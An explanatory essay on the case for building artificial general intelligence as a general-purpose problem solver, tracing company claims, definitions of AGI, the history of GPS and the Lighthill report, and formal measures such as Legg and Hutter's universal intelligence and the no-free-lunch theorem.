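# Artificial general intelligence as a general-purpose problem solver: the arguments for pursuing it and the objections

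## What is claimed, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Several leading AI companies are trying to build one. They justify the effort by promising that a single general problem solver would help solve most other problems, from disease to energy.

The shortest version of that promise dates from 2010, when Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy and video-game developer who had then studied neuroscience, was seeking investors for DeepMind, a new company that started with a couple of million dollars. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis recalled the business plan as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He said people were confused, "but we really meant it."

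He said that "solving intelligence" meant building AGI and, ideally, learning something about the human mind on the way. "Everything else" meant the big questions in science and medicine. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, but he decided that there were too many big questions for anyone to tackle in a lifetime, so the sensible thing was to build a tool that would speed up the experts in every field. He now interprets "everything else" more broadly, to include economic productivity and much more, and he expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed.

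Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis ran it until August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, where Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that AI should now prove its worth by helping to cure diseases like cancer, so both steps of the plan are still in place. Others have adopted similar plans. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left on the day of the announcement to co-found a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

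OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises that the benefits of AGI will come through the economy. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) give the company three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth through faster science, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. In an earlier statement, *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that people will do things with AI that dwarf what they did with steam engines or electricity. He also gave the prospect of universal prosperity as the reason OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power on a relatively small revenue.

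Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is more guarded. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Anthropic's legal purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, a more modest aim than solving everything else. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He began by explaining that he had said so little about the benefits because he did not want to sound like a propagandist and disliked hearing company leaders talk like prophets. He then argued that most people underestimate how radical the benefits could be, and picked out five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning.

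### What counts as AGI

A plan to build AGI and then use it to solve other problems needs a test for when AGI has been built, and the companies differ on that test. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The programmer Simon Willison dated the charter to April 2018 and found from an archived copy that the definition had not changed since at least March 2019. Under this definition, OpenAI could declare success once its systems did most paid work better than people and largely unsupervised, even if they had discovered nothing.

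The definition leaves open whether "most" means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and how nursing and roofing fit in. Such questions can matter legally. OpenAI once planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, and Willison immediately saw the difficulty of signing an agreement that depended on knowing when AGI had arrived.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He uses the human mind as the standard because, he says, the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible. He argues that nobody can be sure a machine is fully general until it can match everything that brains have achieved, Einstein's included.

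He would want a system to be consistent, with no odd gaps in its competence even after an exhaustive scientific search for them, and capable of real invention. To test invention, he suggests training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Another test is to ask for a new game as elegant as Go, since DeepMind's AlphaGo only found new strategies within the existing game. He would want several such successes before treating a system as even a candidate for AGI. When he spoke to Manyika, he thought the systems of the day were not close, because they lacked true creativity and could still get elementary mathematics wrong if someone reworded the question. By August 2026 he felt that AGI was near, though he did not tie that feeling to either test.

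Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI". By this he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone for days or weeks. His definition also requires that the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 and said that such a system could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

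A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. If it kept accounts, wrote software, drafted contracts and answered customers better than people do but never had an original idea, OpenAI might well call it AGI, but Hassabis could not. A system with Einstein's intellect but no body could pass Hassabis's tests and still miss OpenAI's threshold, if enough of the world's paid work turns out to need hands. The promise to solve everything else depends on the more demanding definition, since curing a disease that nobody understands takes discovery. A company that reached only the economic threshold would own an enormously valuable product but would still have to fulfill that promise.

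### General and specialised systems

The alternative to AGI is a specialised system, built for a single task or family of tasks. The best-known example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program behind Hassabis's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein folds from the protein's sequence of amino acids. An average protein could in principle take about 10^300 shapes, and checking them one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold learned what plausible shapes look like from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades with expensive equipment. It therefore needs to search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and it gives an answer in seconds. Within a year DeepMind had used it on all 200 million proteins known to science.

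Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict protein structures, and separate systems to forecast the weather, play Go and control the plasma in nuclear fusion reactors. A general problem solver would do all of these jobs without having to be rebuilt for each. The closest systems today are the large models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which learn from vast amounts of text and other data and take instructions in ordinary language.

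The line between narrow and general systems is blurry. DeepMind's early program DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen, so it was general across Atari games, though useless for anything else. A method can also work on problems that a particular system using it can't handle. Hassabis saw protein folding as much like Go, with a vast space of possibilities that a learned sense of what is plausible could narrow down. His team then applied the approach they had used for Go to protein folding.

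This history doesn't quite fit the 2010 plan, because the most celebrated piece of "everything else" so far came from AlphaFold, a specialised system, in 2020, before step one was finished. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis called AlphaFold the "proof point" for using AI to improve human health. A sceptic could also cite it as proof that such advances didn't have to wait for AGI.

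### What general systems can do in December 2026

General models have since taken on specialist work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) described how an internal research version of Claude designed small proteins meant to bind tightly to the toxins in scorpion venom, a job that would once have gone to protein designers with dedicated software. Claude worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, and two outside companies tested 211 of the designs in the laboratory. Designing such proteins is an early step in making a drug, and it usually takes a specialist weeks or months for each target, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

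Physics offers a cleaner test, because an outsider set it. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, Matt von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies with a problem from his former subfield. The task was to compute a scattering amplitude in a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to work out how likely particles are to interact in a given way. They calculate them as a series of corrections, counted in "loops", and each further loop is much harder than the last. Von Hippel asked for nine loops, and Claude completed the calculation within a month. He had chosen a computation because he knew from experience how hard this kind of work was, whereas nobody can tell how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it.

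In mathematics, AI had by then solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Hassabis had told Manyika that posing a problem of that quality would be much harder than solving a difficult one, and he wants AGI to pose such problems.

The everyday uses probably matter more to most people. Amodei wrote in January that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing nearly all their coding to AI. Security teams have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office is tracking an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it uses Claude to produce a situation report in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day.

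People disagree about how far AI will advance. Von Hippel has heard well-informed people predict superintelligence within a few years, and others predict just as confidently that models like Claude are near the limit of their abilities and will never do impressive work in physics. The prediction about physics has already proved wrong. The companies still speak of AGI as something they have yet to achieve.

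### The five premises

People usually justify pursuing AGI with a slogan, a mission statement or an essay about the future, and seldom with a worked-out argument. The justification rests on five premises.

1. **Problem-solving ability can be general.** One kind of ability carries over from field to field, so a system that had it could turn to biology, law or engineering without a redesign. Hassabis points to the brain, which evolved for hunting and gathering and went on to invent the scientific method.

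2. **The problems that matter are of a kind such ability can solve.** A protein has a shape, and a laboratory can check a prediction of it. It is much less clear what would count as a solution to peace or to meaning, both of which are on Amodei's list.

3. **Intelligence is the scarce input, so the solver should come first.** This is the leverage argument: building a general solver and then applying it is cheaper or faster than working on each problem directly. The argument weakens wherever something other than intelligence is in short supply. Amodei concedes part of this within his own definition, where he allows that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world to respond.

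4. **One general system is a better route than many specialised ones.** Hassabis expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from connections between distant fields. A program that knows only proteins will not make them.

5. **The time to build it is now, and the organisation making the argument should be the one to do it.** Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind set out to be the first company to build AGI. OpenAI holds in its charter that it must itself be at the cutting edge, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", though it also undertakes to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious rival gets close first.

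A person can reject any one of the premises, and each rejection leads to a different objection. Someone who rejects the first thinks there is nothing to build. Someone who rejects the second expects a machine that is brilliant at the wrong things, and someone who rejects the third expects its progress to be held up by slow steps such as clinical trials. Someone who rejects the fourth wants more systems like AlphaFold, each built for a specific problem.

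The fifth premise differs from the others because someone could believe that AGI would be the best tool anyone ever made and still want it twenty years later, or from a public laboratory. It is also the premise a company most needs to justify what it is doing this year, and the one least related to the nature of intelligence.

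## The first general problem solver, and why the field turned away from it

The first premise, that one kind of problem-solving ability carries over from field to field, is much older than the companies that now depend on it. In August 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", a term McCarthy had coined. Their proposal rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped ten researchers could make a significant advance on some part of this problem in two months.

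Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program, the Logic Theorist, to the 1956 workshop. They had written it with the programmer Cliff Shaw, and it could only prove theorems in symbolic logic. In 1957 the three began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which was meant to use a method that did not depend on the subject. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* described it at the end of 1958.

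They also wanted a theory of how people think. They asked students to talk aloud while working on logic problems and modelled the program's method on the transcripts. Their larger hope was for one program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Peter Norvig called this a "grandiose vision" in the textbook chapter *GPS* (1992). Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create". In 1958 he and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, and the machine that beat the champion, IBM's Deep Blue, could only play chess.

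### How GPS worked

To use GPS, a person first had to describe the problem in terms of states and operators. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an operator is a move together with the conditions under which it is allowed. The person specified a starting state, a goal state and the operators, then added a table listing the kinds of difference that could exist between two states and the operators that might reduce each one. Course notes from the University of Texas, *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, describe the result as a "generalized state-space search mechanism". The program searched for a path from one state to another, using the table to choose which operators to try first.

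GPS worked through three kinds of goal, each of which could set up another:

1. To transform one state into another, it compared them. If they matched, it had finished. If not, it picked the most important difference and made reducing that difference its next goal.
2. To reduce a difference, it looked in the table for a relevant operator and made applying that operator its next goal.
3. To apply an operator, it checked whether the current state met the operator's conditions. If so, it made the move. If not, it set itself the goal of transforming the current state into one that did, which took it back to the first step.

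Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means–ends analysis. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how it works. Three disks, small, middle and large, sit on peg A in order of size, with the large one at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, using peg B as a spare and never putting a disk on a smaller one.

Suppose the person preparing the problem has ranked the position of the large disk as the most important difference, then the middle one, then the small one. GPS detects that the large disk is on A and should be on C. It can't yet apply the operator that moves the disk there, because the other two disks are on top of it and neither may be on C when it arrives. Moving them both to B becomes a subgoal. GPS starts with the middle disk because it is the larger of the two, but that disk can't move to B while the small disk is on top of it or on B. The small disk therefore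 has to go to C, and GPS can move it there immediately, so it does.

| Move | Disk and pegs | What the move achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small, A to C | Frees the middle disk and keeps B clear for it |
| 2 | Middle, A to B | Uncovers the large disk |
| 3 | Small, C to B | Clears peg C |
| 4 | Large, A to C | Removes the most important difference |
| 5 | Small, B to A | Frees the middle disk again and keeps C clear |
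| 6 | Middle, B to C | Removes the second difference |
| 7 | Small, A to C | Removes the last difference |

GPS solved the puzzle in seven moves, the fewest possible, largely because the person had ranked the largest disk first. If the person had ranked the small disk first, the program would have moved it to C early and then had to undo that work every time a bigger disk needed to pass. "Deal with the largest disk first" is most of what there is to understand about this puzzle, and the person supplied that rule to GPS.

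The method could also fail on simple problems. *The general problem solver (GPS)*, a set of notes by the programmer zwpdbh on the simplified version of GPS in Norvig's textbook, describes several failures. In one example, a parent wants to drive a son to school, but the car doesn't work. Repairing it requires phoning the shop, which requires the shop's number. If the program may get the number by asking the shop, it must already be in contact with the shop, so it gets stuck in a loop. When the program has two goals, such as having money and getting the boy to school, achieving one may undo the other. Given the goals of jumping off a cliff and landing safely, Norvig's first version jumps before checking whether it has an operator for landing, which it doesn't. His later version fixed some of these faults by keeping track of the goals in progress and planning before acting.

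### What GPS could and could not do

George Ernst, a doctoral student who worked with Newell, tested GPS thoroughly. Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, discussed the difficulty of describing different problems to one program. They published the full study in 1969 as a book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. Ernst and Newell tried the program on eleven tasks, most of them puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, measuring out water with two jugs, and getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. GPS also parsed simple sentences, continued series of letters, proved a theorem in logic and did a little symbolic integration, the part of calculus that works backwards from a rate of change. It failed on the walk across the seven bridges of Königsberg, which Euler had proved impossible in the eighteenth century.

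This was broad for a program of the 1960s. But for every task, somebody had to write out the objects, the operators, the differences and their ranking in a notation that GPS could use. Ernst also had to substantially rework how GPS represented objects and goals before it could accept some of the tasks. GPS therefore did not fully meet the definition of a general problem solver as a system that needs no rebuilding for each field.

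Ernst and Newell concluded that there is a trade-off between generality and power. A notation that can express many kinds of problem gives the program less structure to exploit in any one of them. For example, GPS solved a few simple integrals, while SAINT, a program James Slagle wrote in 1961 just for integration, solved 84 of the 86 problems he gave it, many of them from university examinations.

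Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the first programs each took on one hard, well-defined task, such as chess. From about 1965 researchers complained that such programs had no common sense, and they turned to small artificial problems, such as how a monkey could reach some bananas. By 1975 attention had returned to large, real problems. Newell warned that he was a partisan in some of this history, but as the co-author of GPS, he had little reason to exaggerate its difficulties.

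### The combinatorial explosion

The eleven tasks were all small. The puzzle with three disks on three pegs has only 27 legal arrangements, so a program could solve it by trying them all. A program can't do this for larger problems because the number of possible sequences of moves multiplies at every step. If each state allows *b* moves (the branching factor), there are *b*^*d* sequences of *d* moves.

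If a problem has ten possible moves at each step, a computer that checks a million sequences a second can check every sequence of six moves in one second. Checking every sequence of ten moves takes nearly three hours, and twenty moves takes about three million years. A computer a thousand times faster would get only three moves further in the same time. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion, and it explains why researchers could not simply wait for better machines to make GPS practical.

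Means–ends analysis was supposed to limit the explosion, and in the right conditions it does. If a program knows a halfway point that the solution must pass through, a twenty-move problem becomes two ten-move problems, and the search time falls from three million years to less than six hours. If it also has a rule that safely discards eight of the ten moves at every step, even the undivided problem has only about a million sequences left, which take one second to search. But someone has to know the halfway point or the rule. Researchers call such a rule of thumb a heuristic. A heuristic that works well in chess is usually useless in chemistry, and a bad one can discard the solution.

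### The Lighthill report and the replies

The Science Research Council, Britain's main funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill to review AI because it was receiving more and more grant applications in the field. Lighthill was an applied mathematician at Cambridge, known for his work on fluid flow. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers, and presented the result as the personal view of a lay person. The council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973).

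Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of two of them, automation for particular practical purposes and computer models of the brain and nervous system. He criticised the work in between, which he called "building robots", though it included programs that only played games or solved puzzles. He found the evidence encouraging for programs that drew on detailed human experience of a specialised subject, but "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs". He recognised the general program as the field's long-term goal, but it seemed to him "as remote as ever".

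He mainly blamed the combinatorial explosion. His examples included machine translation, which had consumed enormous sums for very little, and chess programs, which after twenty-five years of work played only at the level of a good English county club player. He argued that even the intelligence in those programs was human, because experienced people had worked out how to score a position and the computer followed their instructions quickly. He also reported letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and a superhuman one by 2000. He preferred the view that nobody should expect such highly general systems in the twentieth century, and he was right.

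Lighthill's report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and their funders that lasted almost a decade, according to an overview in its online edition. The report did not recommend specific cuts. It was influential because it gave a funding body reason to doubt that AI was a single subject.

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, one of Britain's two main centres for AI, replied in the same volume. He said the disputed middle category was basic research with its own clear aim, to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that the two kinds of work Lighthill liked could flourish without it.

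McCarthy, by then at Stanford, had drafted his own reply by December 1973. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* he complained, much as Sutherland had, that Lighthill's scheme left no room for studying how problem solving works, regardless of who or what does it. He wrote that looking ahead seems necessary in chess whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it.

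Some of McCarthy's rebuttals were sharper. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a success for conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that those systems followed radio signals to a straight, clear runway, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would take AI. But he lost a £250 bet on chess programs improving by 1978, when the chess master David Levy beat that year's best program.

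McCarthy, though, conceded much of Lighthill's argument about general-purpose programs. He wrote that someone in AI occasionally has an idea for a general scheme that could handle any problem once the machine has the necessary knowledge. He named GPS as an example and said that belief in it had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when, but the inventors were mistaken. He expected that one such scheme would probably succeed eventually, and he asked future inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". So McCarthy and Lighthill agreed that GPS had failed as a general solver. They disagreed about whether research on general methods was still worth funding, which the failure of GPS could not settle.

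### Knowledge in place of method

By then Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, had an alternative. From 1965 he and his colleagues at Stanford built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which an instrument has broken it. The atoms in a sizeable molecule can fit together in a vast number of ways. DENDRAL used rules from expert chemists to eliminate most arrangements, then listed the rest in order of plausibility. Lighthill himself called it an excellent example of successful work and credited its success to the chemical detail.

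Feigenbaum argued that an expert's power comes mainly from knowing a great deal about the subject and only slightly from skill in reasoning, an idea he later called the knowledge principle. In a 1971 paper on DENDRAL and generality, he, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg observed that people are the best general problem solvers known, yet are weak and shallow outside their specialities. The principle inspired a generation of "expert systems", programs containing hundreds or thousands of rules that engineers collected by interviewing specialists.

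Newell doubted some researchers' claim that knowledge had replaced search as the basis of the field. He noticed that the new programs often still used search, and that where they didn't, the problems were very easy given the knowledge the programs already had. He argued that an intelligent system needs to search through possible solutions and also through its own memory, for knowledge to guide the first search. The first search can grow unmanageably large, but the second need not. Expert systems also support his view because their reasoning methods could be reused. Engineers removed the medical rules from MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections, and applied the general reasoning method that remained to other subjects. GPS had pioneered this separation of method from knowledge.

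The expert systems lacked an easy way to acquire knowledge. Interviewing specialists was slow, much of what they knew was hard to put into rules, and a program failed on problems even slightly outside its subject. In principle a team could build a general solver by writing down enough rules about everything, but each new field required another set of interviews.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

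In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a national programme to build a fifth generation of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge. Earlier generations had run on valves, transistors and then chips. The Information Processing Society of Japan's computer museum describes the technical goal as new computer technology for "knowledge-based information processing". A central institute, ICOT, would build machines that made a great many logical inferences in parallel and ran programs written as statements in logic.

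In October 1981, the planners' chairman, Tohru Moto-oka, presented the plan in Tokyo. It listed social aims for the new computers, which were to raise productivity in sectors where it was low, such as farming and services, save energy and resources, and help the country cope with an ageing population. According to an online history, KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, a senior ministry official also presented the project in 1984 as an answer to the country's software crisis and a step towards an advanced information society. AI companies make a similar case for AGI, though this project was funded by a government.

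The plan alarmed other countries. In 1983 Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck wrote a book to warn Americans about it. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which restored substantial funding for AI there after the cuts that followed the Lighthill report.

In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) put the investment at ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built working inference machines and the software to run them. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations improved so fast that few customers had reason to buy special hardware for logic. In 1992, as the main programme ended, its leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once found the project too reckless now complained that it had failed to reach its grand goals.

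The project has defenders. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its primary aim was basic research for the benefit of the international community. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the plan was the most valuable part because it brought the leading experts together and built a consensus about the future. As a research programme, the project did produce what its engineers set out to build. But Nakamura and Shibuya's claim is hard to reconcile with the 1981 plan, which listed meeting international competition among its aims, and nobody has shown that inference machines helped farming or the elderly. The planners had assumed that a lack of good reasoning was holding back progress on those problems, which is an early form of the third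 premise.

### What changes when a system learns

Today's models acquire their knowledge through training, which removes the main obstacle that stopped GPS and the expert systems. A user can describe the Tower of Hanoi to Claude or ChatGPT in ordinary language, without drawing up a table of differences, and the same training has already taught the model a great deal about puzzles, chemistry and law. Feigenbaum was right that expertise needs a lot of specific knowledge, but that no longer limits a machine to one subject, because adding another no longer takes a team of interviewers.

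Learning also refutes Lighthill's argument that the intelligence in a chess program must be human. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, learned how to score positions by playing against itself, and within hours was beating the strongest conventional program. By the late 1990s, trained neural networks were reading the amounts on a sizeable share of American cheques, although Lighthill had thought machine recognition of handwriting "completely out of reach". His argument that the intelligence is human holds up better for language models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote.

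The combinatorial explosion is still a problem. AlphaZero still searched through possible moves, as Newell would have expected, but it had learned which few were worth considering. AlphaFold narrowed down the possible shapes of a protein in much the same way. Like other heuristics, learned ones can mislead a system, particularly when a problem is unlike anything in its training.

GPS also needed a test for whether it had reached the goal, and training does not supply one for an ill-structured problem such as how to bring about peace. Success on small problems also does not show how a method will do on large ones. GPS solved the three-disk puzzle perfectly, but its inventors were wrong about nearly everything they expected to follow. The evidence for today's systems is much better because it includes hard problems that outsiders chose, but McCarthy's request for guarded language still applies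 to forecasts that go beyond the evidence.

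## Whether problem-solving ability can be general

GPS failed because people had to supply most of its intelligence, but its failure doesn't settle whether another system could have an ability that carries over from field to field, as the first premise requires. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that people who talk about such an ability know what they mean, because he finds most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined, and a power to solve any problem is mystical. He adds that no logician has ever worked out what general intelligence would ideally consist of.

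People who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this *g*, or general intelligence. Pinker compares *g* to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. *g* sums up many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. Because it comes from comparing people with one another, it can't show what share of all possible problems people can handle.

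### Universal intelligence

Something like the model Pinker wanted already existed. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed that as a formula. Shane Legg helped to popularise the term AGI and later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, so the people who planned to "solve intelligence" had a mathematical idea of what that could mean.

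Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ,π)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be any system that chooses actions in response to what it observes |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward, possibly with an element of chance |
| V(μ,π) | The total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
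| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Σ | The sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

Legg and Hutter took the idea of rewards from animal research, which uses them because researchers cannot tell a rat what its goal is. They capped the total reward to avoid fixing how far ahead an agent must plan. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

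The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler. An agent that favors simple rules will do well, on average, if simple environments carry most of the weight.

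Complexity here means the length of the shortest description. A string of a trillion zeros is simple, because a very short program can print it, while most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. A complex environment can still be easy. If it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, any agent will score perfectly.

Suppose only two environments existed, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other of 10, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. Agent A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one, and agent B does the reverse. A's universal intelligence is then about 0.113 and B's about 0.013. Both agents score 0.9 in their better environment, but A's is much higher overall because the simple environment has 128 times the weight of the complex one.

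Legg and Hutter applied the same reasoning to IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue. Chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it can get a little reward in almost every environment. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

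AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or compute any agent's exact score, because K is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest description of something requires ruling out all the shorter programs. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine which ones do.

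Legg and Hutter accepted this, but replied that a definition need not also serve as a test, and that building tests into a definition can ruin it. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. An examiner could still estimate an agent's score by trying it on a sample of randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness proposed a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They argued that researchers need a more precise definition of intelligence to reliably measure progress towards general machines.

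### How the score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine makes only a limited difference to complexity, because any such machine can run programs written for another if it first gets a translator of fixed length. But a translator of just 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. If a different machine swapped the complexities of the two environments in the example above, agent B would be the more intelligent one.

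Legg and Hutter conceded that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that with an unlucky choice of machine, AIXI can score almost as low as possible.

The proof starts from the first action that AIXI would take. In some environment, that action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. The reference machine can be chosen so that this environment has a very short description and therefore carries 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

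A similar choice of weights can give almost any agent a high intelligence score. This happens if most of the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, such as doing nothing, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. An agent that does nothing then scores close to the maximum. An AIXI that starts with these weights will also do nothing, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It could discover its mistake only by trying something else, which it avoids because it expects to lose all future reward.

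Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They discuss allowing only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

Others object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simple theories have served scientists well in our world, but that success can't be assumed in a formula meant to cover every computable world.

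So Pinker's complaint needs amending. General intelligence does have an ideal model, but it gives a definite answer only after someone decides how much each kind of problem matters, and that decision can't be derived mathematically. Legg and Hutter's weights may not even favour people. They noted that much of the human brain is "quite specialised" for processing sensory information, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore a human. Hassabis treats the human mind as the one proof that general intelligence is possible, so he must mean a different kind of generality.

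### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready showed that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

A small example shows why. Someone is looking for water at three sites, at the top, middle and bottom of a hillside. Each site is either dry (0) or wet (1), which gives eight possible layouts, written here from top to bottom: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The searcher drills one site at a time, never repeats a site, and stops on striking water.

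If all eight layouts are equally likely, the first hole has water in four of them, wherever the searcher drills. If it is dry, four layouts remain, and any untried site is wet in two of them. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 within one try, 3/4 within two and 7/8 within three, or 1 − 2^(−*k*) within *k* tries. Every strategy has the same chances, because the results so far contain no information about the remaining sites.

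If water runs downhill, so that every site below a wet one is also wet, only four layouts can occur, listed here from top to bottom: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A searcher who starts at the bottom finds water at once in three of them, while one who starts at the top does so in only one. If an unusual rock formation reversed the pattern, starting at the top would find water at once in three layouts and starting at the bottom in only one.

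| Layouts that can occur | Drill top first | Drill middle first | Drill bottom first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wet below any wet site | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Wet above any wet site | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Starting at the bottom is a specialised method that works well on ordinary hills and badly on reversed ones. A broader method is to drill the top and bottom sites. Suppose the searcher knows that the hill follows one of the two patterns but not which, so that six layouts are equally likely. Drilling the top and bottom finds water in five of the six, while drilling two neighbouring sites finds it in only four. The broader method does worse only on layout 010, where just the middle site is wet, and that layout never occurs on these hills.

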